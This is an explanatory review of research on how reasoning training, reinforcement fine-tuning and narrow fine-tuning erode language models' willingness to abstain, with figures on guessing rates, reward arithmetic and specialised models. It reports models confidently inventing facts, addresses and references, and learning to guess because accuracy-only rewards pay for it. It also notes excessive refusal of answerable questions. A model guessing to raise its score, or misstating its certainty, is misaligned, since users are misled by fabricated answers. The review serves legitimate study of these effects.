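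Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the assistants they came from. DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B, trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, had an abstention recall of 46%, against 66% for its parent, Llama 3.3 70B. The other model, s1.1, is a version of Qwen2.5-32B fine-tuned on only about 1,000 worked problems. Its recall was 43%, against 71% for its parent.

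The average drop is 24 percentage points, which the paper reports as "24%". In relative terms, the two models' recall is 30% and 39% lower than that of their parent models. Both learned by imitating worked examples, so SFT can cause this drop without reinforcement learning.

The models also abstained less in mathematics, even though they had learned to reason carefully there. Llama 3.3 already solved more than 97% of the answerable problems in two of the mathematics sets, and on those sets its reasoning version abstained much less and got slightly fewer answers right. The models often made up the facts missing from a problem and then solved it. They gave definite answers even when their written reasoning expressed doubt.

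As the team raised the limit on s1.1's reasoning from 512 to 4,096 tokens, the model's accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed flat or fell. The DeepSeek model showed the same pattern on two of the four datasets. On the other two, it usually stopped reasoning before reaching the limit, so the team could learn little from raising it.

OpenAI's o1 is a partial counterexample. It was among the most accurate models tested, yet its recall was 66%, close to the 69% of GPT-4o, an ordinary assistant from the same company. Changing its reasoning effort had no consistent effect:

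| Effort setting | Science (GPQA) | Grade-school math | MMLU math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 63% | 96% | 71% |
| Medium | 78% | 95% | 70% |
| High | 60% | 95% | 68% |

OpenAI doesn't disclose how it trained o1 or what the setting changes, so this result can't show why the model still abstains. It does suggest that a model can reason well and still abstain.

Some of the lost abstention is also easy to recover. Kirichenko and colleagues used a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation) to tell models not to guess when evidence is insufficient and to question false assumptions. Abstention recall rose in both ordinary and reasoning models, with no significant loss of precision. A deployer could try this in an afternoon, though the researchers doubt that it repairs the underlying problem.

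### The "hallucination tax"

Comparing released models leaves some doubt about which part of the training did the harm. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) ran the reinforcement learning themselves, training four small models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. They told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer, but a correct answer earned a reward of 1 and anything else, including "I don't know", earned 0.

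After training on mathematics, all four models abstained less on all three sets of unanswerable questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of unanswerable word problems before the training and 8% after, and most of the other abstention rates ended at or near zero. One of the three sets contained factual questions, such as "Where are all the aliens?", so abstention fell even on a subject the training didn't cover.

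The team then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and gave a reward of 1 for abstaining on those. The table compares the two kinds of training for the two models that started as assistants.

| | Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | Qwen2.5-7B, with 10% | Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary | Llama-3.1-8B, with 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention, word problems | 8% | 85% | 0% | 79% |
| Abstention, factual questions | 9% | 99% | 1% | 70% |
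| Accuracy, grade-school math | 90% | 85% | 83% | 79% |
| Accuracy, AMC 2023 competition | 57% | 50% | 15% | 12% |

A loss of 5 to 7 points in accuracy is a lot for a company that bought the model to solve problems, though Shi and colleagues call it minimal. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, hardly changed when 10% of the training problems were unanswerable, and learned to abstain only at 30%. Some of the loss may come from bad training data. o3-mini wrote the unanswerable versions, and when two of the researchers checked a sample, about 13% did not qualify.

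The 99% on factual questions is also hard to interpret because all the answerable questions in the study were mathematical. A model that had started refusing every factual question would get the same score. The scoring also counted only the exact phrase "I don't know" in the required format as abstention, so a reply explaining that the problem lacked a number would count as a failure to abstain. This could make the collapse look more complete than it was.

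### Why guessing pays

The collapse in abstention follows from how answers are scored. If a correct answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, a model with probability $p$ of answering correctly scores $p$ on average by answering and 0 by abstaining. Guessing therefore never scores lower than abstaining, and its average score is higher whenever $p$ is above zero.

Now subtract a penalty $k$ for each wrong answer, leaving "I don't know" at 0. Answering pays only if

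$$p - k(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

If the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, a model should answer only when it is more than 50% confident. A penalty of 3 raises that threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. Giving partial credit for abstaining has the same effect. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 and a wrong answer earns 0, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that developers can adjust the size of this credit to trade accuracy against wrong answers.

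The same calculation shows how reinforcement learning removes abstention. If a model abstains on a problem with probability $a$, and is right with probability $p$ when it answers, its expected reward under the ordinary reward scheme is $(1-a)p$. Lowering $a$ raises the expected reward on any problem the model can sometimes solve. On a problem it can never solve, guessing and abstaining both get zero reward, so the reward doesn't push $a$ in either direction.

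In the ordinary runs, the training set was supposed to contain no unanswerable questions, so nothing directly rewarded the models for answering them. The models learned to answer when a guess might be rewarded, and this carried over to unanswerable questions. The result is therefore relevant to any narrow dataset in which every question has an answer.

### Do benchmarks teach models to guess?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) apply this arithmetic to the whole field in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They use "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood. One part of their argument covers pretraining, and the other covers everything after it.

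The part about pretraining compares writing a true statement with recognizing one. Take a mix of half valid statements and half random errors, and use the model as a classifier that accepts any statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. If $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the share it misclassifies (the subscript stands for "is it valid"), the rate at which the model itself generates errors satisfies

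$$\mathrm{err} \ge 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of possible valid statements and errors, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration at the chosen probability. For a birthday, there is one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the middle term is small, and pretraining tends to keep $\delta$ small as well. If a birthday never appeared in the training data, the model can't tell the right date from the wrong ones, and the bound implies that it will make errors. In a simplified setting, the error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in training. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training data contain no errors and include plenty of "I don't know" replies.

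The bound applies to calibrated models, so a model that has learned to stop hallucinating should be poorly calibrated in this sense, because it no longer imitates the distribution of its training text. Reducing hallucination after pretraining may therefore require some loss of calibration. However, the calibration in the theorem is a weaker property than a low ECE, so the result doesn't justify an assistant being right only half the time when it states 90% confidence.

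Post-training could fix errors left by pretraining, but Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks hinder this because developers use scores to choose data, methods and models. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than it would give a mediocre answer containing a hallucination. They propose changing the main benchmarks so that each question states the penalty for a wrong answer, rather than adding another hallucination test.

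*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument, adds an experiment. Four leading models answered each of 4,326 factual questions twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors but also accuracy. The accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro fell from 71% to 61%, but its score with a penalty of 1 for errors rose from 0.43 to 0.52. When the question stated the scoring rule, the method scored higher than ordinary answers for all four models at every penalty tested, including zero. At zero, the rule was never to abstain, so the method chose the better of the two answers instead.

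This shows that a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject a method that reduces hallucination. It doesn't show how often developers have done so. The Tülu results also suggest that benchmarks can't fully explain the changes in abstention, since DPO raised it and SFT lowered it on questions with missing context, even though SFT doesn't score answers for correctness.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) object in *Incentives or Ontology?* that better incentives can't cure hallucination, but training has both raised and lowered abstention recall by 20 points or more. A transformer, the kind of network behind these models, must always produce another token, and they argue that it has no internal sign of having run out of facts. But "I don't know" is also a series of tokens, as they accept, and the calibration of pretrained models is hard to reconcile with the claim that these models carry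 no useful signal. They also cite their earlier experiments with a "Licensing Oracle", an external system that checks claims against a structured store of facts and blocks any that fail. Those experiments show that an outside check can work, but don't rule out training.

A stronger objection to incentives for abstaining is that, even if they work, they may make a model withhold many correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong. To bring that down to 5% by abstaining, the model has to withhold 52% of its correct answers, because its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones well enough. An error penalty sets how confident the model must be to answer, but doesn't by itself improve that separation. Users may not accept an assistant that withholds half of what it knows.

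### Newer models still guess

AbstentionBench tested models from 2024 and early 2025. The 2026 experiment by Kalai and colleagues tested newer ones, and we can calculate from its scores how often each model abstained when given only the question. Accuracy is the share of right answers, and the score with a penalty of 1 is that share minus the share of wrong answers. The remaining responses are abstentions.

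| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, as a share of all not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 86% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 48% |

The calculation uses rounded scores, so each figure could be off by a point or more. Even so, three of the four models nearly always guessed when they didn't have the right answer, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 abstained about half the time. A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank Claude last, 12 points behind GPT-5 and Grok 4, but with a penalty of 1 it scored slightly higher than both.

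All four models abstained more when the question stated a higher penalty for errors, but they still answered far too often. At penalties of 3 and 9, each model scored below zero, so it would have done better by declining every question.

Another test is to ask models about invented subjects, since any information they give about them is false. For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) created 62,411 terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry", by recombining pieces of real ones, and discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They asked 23 models whether each thing existed, or asked about its meaning, date or place as if it did. The table shows how often some of the models failed to abstain on a sample of the invented terms.

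| | Does it exist? | Meaning | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.3% | 33.2% | 12.5% | 16.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8% | 37.0% | 7.0% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% | 14.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 4.1% | 54.8% | 55.0% | 72.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 2.4% | 41.0% | 30.5% | 43.9% |

Models usually recognized an invented term when asked whether it existed, but many went along with it when the question assumed it existed. Google's newer models show no steady improvement. Gemini 3.6 Flash did worse than 3.5 Flash on every kind of question except those that asked whether the term existed.

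Jung and Gonen also found more hallucination in reasoning models than in others, but unlike Kirichenko and colleagues, they didn't compare each reasoning model with the model it was trained from. Ordinary assistants differed from one another just as much. Over the whole benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B failed to abstain on 7% of questions and Google's Gemma 3 12B on 73%. Llama's figure is low partly because it abstains more in general, since it also abstained more often than most models on questions about real terms.

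More reasoning reduced guessing in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, but increased it in s1.1. The GPT-OSS-20B comparison leaves out replies that ran past the length limit, including many at medium effort, so the true effect may be smaller. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also reports that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than earlier models, "especially when reasoning". Reasoning training did cause harm in 2025, but the harm seems to depend on how developers do the training.

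Guessing has lasted longer. According to Live in the Future, a technology website, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis found that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scored 57% on its test of factual knowledge, the highest accuracy yet, but gave wrong answers to nearly nine in ten questions beyond its knowledge. That report is secondhand, though the rate of wrong answers is close to the 86% calculated above for GPT-5. None of these tests includes the models that the leading companies released in autumn 2026.

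Jung and Gonen noticed that commercial chatbots often abstain on an invented term after a web search finds nothing, which hides some of the problem. But a hospital or security agency may not be able to let its model search the web, and even with search, a model can still make up an answer about a rare term that returns a few results.

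## What happens to "I don't know" after fine-tuning on a narrow dataset?

The reasoning models lost abstention because they were trained on problems that nearly always had an answer. Companies usually fine-tune an assistant for a more modest purpose, such as teaching it their contracts or improving its answers to one kind of question. Two studies have counted abstentions after this kind of training, mainly in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Abstention almost disappeared in one study, while in the other the model still declined roughly a fifth to a half of the questions it should have declined, depending on the type of question.

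### Learning facts by heart

Shen and colleagues, whose experiment produced the "Ringo Starr" answer, fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on facts that neither model could have met in pretraining. They used three datasets:

- PISTOL describes 20 invented contracts between invented companies, with 20 questions about each.
- TOFU describes 200 invented authors, also with 20 questions each.
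- The third set covers real news events from after both models' training data ended.

The models learned these facts more or less perfectly. In the first version of *Don't Make It Up* (2025), fully fine-tuned copies scored 1.000 for word overlap with the expected answers on the PISTOL and TOFU questions they had trained on.

The team then asked questions that the models had no way of answering. Some 187 were about made-up things, such as the rules of an imaginary sport called "ftszeqohwq". Others were about facts outside a copy's own training data, so a model trained on contracts might be asked about an author. One question was when Jaime Vasquez, one of the invented authors, recognized his inclination towards writing. The original Llama replied that it couldn't find any information on such a person, while the fully fine-tuned copy answered "16" and the LoRA copy answered "1983".

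Full fine-tuning reduced the abstention score to 0.000 in every case. LoRA copies scored a little higher, but human judges never gave one more than 0.152, which means they accepted at most about 15% of its replies as abstentions.

The judges' strict rubric can't explain the zeros, because the published answers from fully fine-tuned copies are definite and false, such as "5." for the warranty period in a contract the model had never seen, or "953 Aupudl Street." for a delivery address. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, since a model that abstained on 2% of questions would have only about a 2% chance of never abstaining in 187 attempts.

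It is harder to say how far the score fell, because the team didn't report a starting rate. They said only that they had checked, before the experiments, that both assistants admitted ignorance on the made-up questions. Human judges found that one copy trained with extra safeguards abstained on 95.4% of questions, so a model of this size can pass the test almost perfectly, and the starting rate was probably high.

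These questions were also easy to decline. In one reply, the original Llama wrote that the company names looked randomly generated. On the more varied questions in AbstentionBench, most ordinary assistants abstained only 60 to 70% of the time, so their abstention rates would have had less room to fall. Still, a model that makes up a street address for a company called "Kbyymf SA" is unlikely to abstain more often when the company sounds real.

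### Learning a type of question

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, trained models to answer questions from a particular source rather than to memorize a closed set of facts. (This is a different Shi from the one who measured the "hallucination tax".) They used five assistants from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and four datasets: HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles; Natural Questions, whose questions come from real web searches; MedMCQA, which contains medical entrance exam questions; and BioASQ, which contains biomedical questions written by experts.

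They then measured what they call honesty on five benchmarks that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. The table shows the scores of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after fine-tuning on HotpotQA or MedMCQA. "Difference" is the refusal rate on unanswerable questions minus the refusal rate on answerable ones, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Unanswerable questions | F1, HotpotQA | Difference, HotpotQA | F1, MedMCQA | Difference, MedMCQA |
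|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | Rest on a false premise | 56.5% | 23.3 | 58.5% | 28.6 |
| NEC | Concern concepts that don't exist | 35.5% | 13.8 | 45.1% | 20.6 |
| RefuNQ | Search questions altered to include such concepts | 32.4% | 17.1 | 52.4% | 29.6 |
| KUQ | Have no known answer | 68.5% | 50.1 | 67.5% | 48.1 |
| SelfAware | Have no agreed or definite answer | 67.0% | 51.1 | 62.7% | 45.9 |

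F1, the harmonic mean of abstention precision and recall, can be misleading here. On a test where half the questions are unanswerable, a model that refuses everything has 50% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of 66.7%. Such a model would be useless, but its F1 is higher than the fine-tuned model's on FalseQA, NEC and RefuNQ.

Together, though, the two scores allow an estimate of recall, which is the figure we need for a comparison with Shen and colleagues. Write $F$ for F1 and $d$ for the difference, both as fractions. If a benchmark has equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, then

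$$\text{recall} = \frac{F\,(1-d)}{2\,(1-F)}$$

After fine-tuning on HotpotQA, this gives a recall of about 50% on FalseQA, 24% on NEC, 20% on RefuNQ and 54% on KUQ. After MedMCQA, the figures are about 50%, 33%, 39% and 54%. The formula doesn't work for SelfAware, because an even split would imply a negative refusal rate on answerable questions. But recall can't be lower than the difference, so on SelfAware it must be at least 51% after HotpotQA and 46% after MedMCQA.

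The fine-tuned model still abstained on about half of the questions that nobody can answer, but on a much smaller share of those about invented concepts. This may be because the wording of a question that nobody can answer often shows that it is unanswerable, as with "What is the meaning of life?" A question about an invented mineral reads just like one about a real mineral, so the model has to rely on its own knowledge to tell them apart. The difference on FalseQA is small largely because the model also refused answerable questions, about 26% of them after fine-tuning on HotpotQA, by the same estimate.

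The main results don't show how much of this is damage from fine-tuning, because they compare the fine-tuned model with several repaired versions of it but not with the original. A plot for the HotpotQA run does show honesty falling substantially during training. We can't calculate the original model's score from the paper's headline claim that its remedy recovers 33.25% of the lost honesty. After training on HotpotQA, the average F1 was 52.0%, and the remedy raised it to 72.8%. If that gain were 33.25% of the loss, the original would have scored about 115%, which is above the maximum possible score of 100%.

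For invented concepts, the PHANTOMBENCH results above provide a rough baseline. Llama 3.1 8B abstained on about 74% of questions about the meaning of an invented term. After fine-tuning, the estimated abstention rate on NEC is 24 to 33%. The questions and the judging differ, so the difference between these figures isn't a measure of the loss, but a gap of 40 points or more is hard to explain without a real decline.

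It is also unclear how much the model gained in exchange. After training, its accuracy was 30.7% on HotpotQA and 10.3% on MedMCQA. MedMCQA questions have four options, so random guessing would score 25%. The team must have tested something harder than choosing a letter, perhaps by leaving out the options, but such a low score doesn't suggest that the model mastered its new field.

### Why the two studies disagree

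A fairer comparison removes part of the disagreement. The scores in the table seem to come from LoRA, since the paper treats full fine-tuning as an additional experiment, so they should be compared with Shen and colleagues' LoRA results, which went up to 15%, and not with the zeros from full fine-tuning. Shen and colleagues also asked mostly about things the model had no record of. The closest equivalents in the table are NEC and RefuNQ, where the estimated recall is 20 to 39%. The gap between 15% and 20% is small, but part of the disagreement remains because 15% was the best LoRA result.

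The most plausible explanation is that Shen and colleagues trained only on unknown facts, so every PISTOL example taught the model to give a definite answer to a question it couldn't have answered before. HotpotQA draws on Wikipedia, which the model had probably seen, so some of the answers would have been familiar. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) indirectly supports this explanation. It reports that models hallucinated more when one type of knowledge in the training data was entirely new, and that this mattered more than the overall share of new facts. PISTOL and TOFU are extreme cases because everything in them is new. However, the paper measured wrong answers to questions about familiar facts, not failures to abstain.

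The format of the answers may also matter. PISTOL's answers are often a bare value, such as "10" for a number of days. The original assistant abstains in a paragraph, so a model that learns to reply with one number also learns not to write that paragraph. The reply "16." to a question about Jaime Vasquez looks like an example, since the question asked "when" and "16." isn't a natural answer to that. But format can't fully explain the loss of abstention. TOFU's answers are full sentences, and abstention also fell to zero after training on TOFU, while some abstention survived training on HotpotQA, whose answers are mostly short.

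The two studies may also differ in how thoroughly the models learned their training data. Shen and colleagues' copies could reproduce their training answers word for word. Shi and colleagues report accuracy on new questions, which doesn't show how well their models had memorized the training questions. If their training was lighter, that alone might explain the remaining gap.

How bad the damage looks depends heavily on the scoring method. In the first version of their study, Shen and colleagues scored each reply by how similar its meaning was to a list of typical admissions of ignorance. Fully fine-tuned copies scored between 0.289 and 0.466. On that scale a perfect admission scored only about 0.65, and anything below 0.5 was usually not an admission. The scores therefore don't mean that the models abstained on 29 to 47% of questions, which would have been similar to the models in the other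 study. When the team later counted actual abstentions after full fine-tuning, it found none.

Both studies used small open models and short factual questions, and neither tested a frontier system. We can't assume, for example, that a model fine-tuned on legal drafting would behave the same way in a long conversation about a contract. A larger model might lose less of its willingness to abstain, but size alone is unlikely to prevent the loss. The 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model that Kirichenko and colleagues tested had recall 20 points below its parent's.

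### How much training does it take?

To test whether a light round of fine-tuning preserves an assistant's willingness to say "I don't know", researchers could train the same assistant several times, changing only the learning rate, the number of passes or the number of examples, and count abstentions each time. Nobody appears to have published a full test of this kind, though several results cover parts of the question.

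Small datasets are evidently not safe. PISTOL has only 400 questions, but full fine-tuning on it removed abstention as completely as training on TOFU's 4,000 did. Both scores were zero, so we can't tell from them whether the larger dataset would have done more harm. The s1.1 reasoning model, which lost 28 points of recall, was trained on only about 1,000 problems.

The number of training passes probably matters. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) followed a model as it trained on a mix of known and unknown facts. During the first one or two passes, the model learned the question-and-answer format, and its accuracy on known facts held out of the training data peaked at 93%. Then it began to learn the unknown facts, and its accuracy on the held-out known facts fell by about 15 points before levelling off. In a second run without the unknown facts, accuracy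 stayed stable.

This experiment measured forgetting, not abstention. If abstention follows the same pattern, stopping after one or two passes over the data would limit the damage, but the model would not have learned the new facts. Stopping early would therefore suit a company that only wants answers in a certain style, but not one that wants its assistant to know its product range.

Sahoo fine-tuned a model with a single pass over trivia questions, and its calibration stayed almost unchanged. This is the most reassuring result so far, but the test had no option to decline, so the model could have become less willing to say "I don't know" without any effect on its score.

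Changing fewer weights helps in some cases but not others. Shen and colleagues also tried sparse fine-tuning, which updates only a randomly chosen part of the weights. After training on PISTOL, this raised Llama's similarity score on the made-up questions from 0.293 to 0.562, but Qwen's only from 0.466 to 0.484. After TOFU, Llama's score rose from 0.324 to 0.452 and Qwen's didn't improve. The sparse runs used a learning rate two or three times as high, which may have cancelled some of the benefit.

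*Omni-Persona* (2026) varied the share of unanswerable questions in the training data for a 3-billion-parameter multimodal model. The model was trained on personalization, which requires finding the right information about a user, using reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. When all the questions were answerable, the model found the most information but almost never abstained. When half were unanswerable, it had the best overall balance between answering and abstaining, but its success at finding information was 9.7 points below the original model's. A smaller share of unanswerable questions offered a better compromise.

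For safety refusals, the evidence is closer to a dose-response curve. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (Heimann and Jacob, 2026) reports that in ordinary fine-tuning on a legal dataset, citations get 81% of the weight in the training loss and the answers themselves get only 5%. The paper introduces a method with an adjustable setting that spreads this weight more evenly. As the setting changed, the erosion of safety refusals changed steadily in one direction, while accuracy on the task stayed matched. Two fine-tuned models can therefore be equally accurate on the task but differ in how much of their earlier training they have lost. Nobody has shown that abstention responds in the same way, and safety refusals are a weak guide to it, but the same experiment would be easy to run with unanswerable questions.

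### Is narrowness itself to blame?

These results all come from narrow training, but they don't show that narrowness caused the loss. PISTOL is also full of unknown facts, has an answer for every question, and mostly uses short replies. A broad dataset with the same features might make a model just as unwilling to say "I don't know".

To isolate the effect of narrow data, researchers would have to fine-tune two copies of the same assistant, one on examples from a single field and the other on the same number of examples from many fields. The two sets would need similar answer lengths and similar shares of facts the assistant didn't already know. No published study seems to have done this. The closest comparisons suggest that breadth matters less than what the assistant learns from the examples.

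In the table, the model fine-tuned on MedMCQA, which covers a single profession, did better on average than the one fine-tuned on HotpotQA, which covers general knowledge. The average difference in refusal rates was 35 points after MedMCQA and 31 after HotpotQA. The medical model did slightly worse on questions nobody can answer and better on the other three benchmarks. This is the opposite of what we would expect if a narrow subject were the main problem, but the datasets differ in too many ways for the comparison to settle the question.

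Broad data don't reliably produce abstention either. *Stick to What You Know* fine-tuned the pretrained Qwen3-4B on two broad collections of instructions, then asked about 500 people and 500 other subjects, many of them obscure. The table shows how many of these requests each model refused. The last row shows Alibaba's assistant of the same size, after full post-training.

| Training data | Refusals, 500 people | Refusals, 500 other subjects |
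|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, 3,468 examples | 4 | 2 |
| Tülu 3, a much larger collection | 1 | 1 |
| Alibaba's full post-training | 243 | 85 |

The two models trained on broad data almost never refused, even though only about 35% of the claims in their biographies were supported by the person's Wikipedia article. The larger collection made no difference. Because these models started from pretrained weights, the result shows that broad training can fail to create abstention, not that it would remove abstention from a finished assistant. The result is also in slight tension with the Tülu results from AbstentionBench, where SFT raised the 70-billion-parameter model's recall by 8 points. However, the smaller Tülu model's recall hardly changed, and Qwen3-4B is smaller still.

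The same study then kept the 3,468 OpenAssistant prompts but changed the answers. It removed claims that the pretrained model couldn't consistently recall, and replaced an answer with a refusal if too little of it remained. After this training, the model refused to answer about 252 of the people and 55 of the other subjects. Because the prompts were the same, their breadth can't explain the change.

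*From Reweighting to Rewriting* reaches a similar conclusion with an even smaller change to the data. It fine-tuned four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, using the same prompts in the same order in every run. In some runs, it rewrote the responses to 2.5% of the examples, chosen as especially influential on abstention. Rewriting them as abstentions raised recall on questions with no known answer, and rewriting them as definite answers lowered it. Deleting the same examples or counting them twice had only weak and inconsistent effects.

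Some of the rewritten examples had a large early effect that faded as training went on, while the effect of others kept growing. A company that checks abstention only once, halfway through fine-tuning, could therefore misjudge the finished model.

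## Do specialised medical, scientific and legal models guess more than general ones?

In the experiments so far, researchers fine-tuned the models themselves. A hospital or university is more likely to download a specialised model that someone else has trained, assuming that a medical model is safer for medical questions. Such a model may guess more than a general one, but that depends on which general model we compare it with.

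The most useful comparison is between a specialized model and the general model its developers started from. If the two behave differently, the added training is probably the reason. A comparison with an unrelated model also reflects differences in size, age and post-training, and even general models varied widely in the PHANTOMBENCH results.

Comparisons suggest that specialised models are often less reliable than the models they were built from, but not that they abstain less. In the broadest comparison, most of the scientific models abstained more often than their parent models when asked for references.

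### Scientific models and their parents

*Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on SciFactCheck, a set of 2,500 prompts about scientific and scholarly concepts, 500 from each of five fields. Each model wrote a 200-word paragraph about a concept and then listed supporting references. Fourteen of the models form seven pairs, each with a scientific model and a general one.

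As a group, the scientific models did worse than the general ones. The team broke each paragraph into separate claims and checked them against a survey or encyclopedia article on the concept. The median score was 0.632 for the scientific models and 0.667 for the general ones. For a smaller selection of models, the team also checked the claims against web search results, and the scientific models scored 0.600 to the general models' 0.647. The scientific models also scored lower on whether their references were real. They gave lower probabilities to their own words but used slightly more assertive language, and the paper concludes that they are less confident internally than they sound.

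These differences are small. Cohen's d, which measures a difference in standard deviations, was 0.15 for claims supported by the article, 0.13 for claims supported by web search, 0.22 for references, 0.15 for assertive wording and 0.36 for token probability. If scores follow a normal distribution, a random reply from the higher-scoring group scores higher than one from the other group about 54% of the time when d is 0.15, and about 60% of the time when d is 0.36. The median certainty of the wording, on a scale from 1 to 6, rose only from 4.837 to 4.869.

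The results also vary a lot between pairs. In the table, cells with two figures give the general model's result first. "Abstentions" are out of 2,500 requests for references.

| General and scientific model | Supported claims | Reference score | Abstentions | Token confidence | Certainty of wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, OpenScholar-8B | 0.65, 0.63 | 0.40, 0.33 | 5, 21 | Fell | No clear change |
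| Qwen2.5-7B, SciLitLLM1.5-7B | 0.65, 0.60 | 0.25, 0.21 | 1, 230 | Fell | Fell |
| Qwen2.5-14B, SciLitLLM1.5-14B | 0.67, 0.60 | 0.32, 0.28 | 1, 40 | Rose | Fell |
| Qwen3-8B, S1-Base-8B | 0.67, 0.61 | 0.27, 0.16 | 3, 110 | Fell | Rose |
| Qwen3-32B, S1-Base-32B | 0.66, 0.61 | 0.37, 0.23 | 3, 304 | Rose | Rose |
| Tulu-2-7B, SciTulu-7B | 0.63, 0.63 | 0.06, 0.01 | 1,223, 91 | Fell | Rose |
| Tulu-2-70B, SciTulu-70B | 0.66, 0.66 | 0.30, 0.18 | 7, 7 | Rose | Rose |

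Only two of the seven scientific models, S1-Base-8B and SciTulu-7B, were both less confident and more assertive than their parents. Token confidence fell in all four pairs with 7 or 8 billion parameters and rose in all three larger pairs. The group comparison exaggerates the overall drop because the general group includes two very confident Llama 2 models that aren't in any of the pairs. Without them, the gap between the groups' average log-probability per token shrinks from 0.032 to 0.013. Token probability is a rough measure of confidence because, over a whole paragraph, it depends on how predictable the wording is as well as on the model's confidence in its facts.

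The evidence for a fall in supported claims is weak for a different reason. Human annotators who judged a sample of claims agreed with the article-based check 61% of the time, barely more than expected by chance (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.05). They agreed more often with the web-based check (69%, kappa 0.27), but it covered only three of the pairs. On that check, SciLitLLM1.5-7B scored lower than its parent, SciTulu-70B about the same, and OpenScholar-8B higher. Abu Ahmad and colleagues think OpenScholar did better because it can retrieve papers.

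The result for references is firmer. The reference score fell in all seven pairs, and the automatic scorer judged about 90% of 115 hand-checked references correctly. But the score also penalizes abstention, because full marks require about five real references per request, and five of the seven scientific models abstained more often than their parents. If a reply without references scores zero, SciLitLLM1.5-7B's 230 abstentions explain more than half of its drop, and it would score about 0.23 on its remaining replies. Abstention can't explain the whole drop for S1-Base-32B, which would still score only 0.26 on the requests it answered, against 0.37 for its parent.

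Abstaining was often the right choice, since only about 30% of the 115 references checked by hand existed. Most of the general models produced a list almost every time, so they must have guessed a lot. Most of the scientific models guessed on fewer requests but did worse on the ones they answered. SciTulu-7B was an exception, abstaining on under 4% of requests while its parent abstained on almost half. SciTulu-7B averaged only 0.2 usable references per request. Both models tended to copy the two example references from the prompt, and the team counted these copies as neither references nor abstentions.

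The abstention counts may be too high because they include replies from which the software couldn't extract any references, and some of those may have been garbled lists. The paragraphs are even weaker evidence about abstention. No model abstained on more than 6 of the 2,500, but the concepts were all real, so there was less reason to decline.

Most of these scientific models were also trained much more heavily than a typical company would train one. SciLitLLM's developers continued its pretraining on nearly 24 billion tokens of textbooks, journals and general text, then fine-tuned it on more than 3 million instructions. Developers who train on that scale may start from a pretrained model rather than the finished assistant. If so, the scientific model and the general model were built separately from the same pretrained model, and part of the difference between them comes from how each team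 turned it into an assistant. The study measures how current scientific models behave, but it can't show that scientific data caused the losses.

### A medical model that sees jargon everywhere

In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, Keng and Sun (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned on medical data, on two tasks about medical vocabulary.

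In the first task, the models chose the correct definition of a medical term from five options. The general model got 76.1% right and the medical model 74.1%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In the second task, the models read a sentence from a patient's record and decided whether a word in it was jargon that a layperson wouldn't understand. Half of the words were jargon, so guessing would score 50%. The general model scored 58.8% and the medical model 53.1%, a statistically significant difference. The general model still scored higher on this task when the researchers reworded the question, changed the definition of jargon or swapped the order of the answers.

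The medical model misclassified 368 words that the general model got right. In 367 of those cases, it called an ordinary word jargon; "elevated" and "vaccination" are typical examples. It was also more confident in its mistakes. Its average log-odds margin was 3.04 when only it was wrong, which corresponds to about 95% confidence in a choice between two options, compared with 1.64, or about 84%, for the general model when only that model was wrong.

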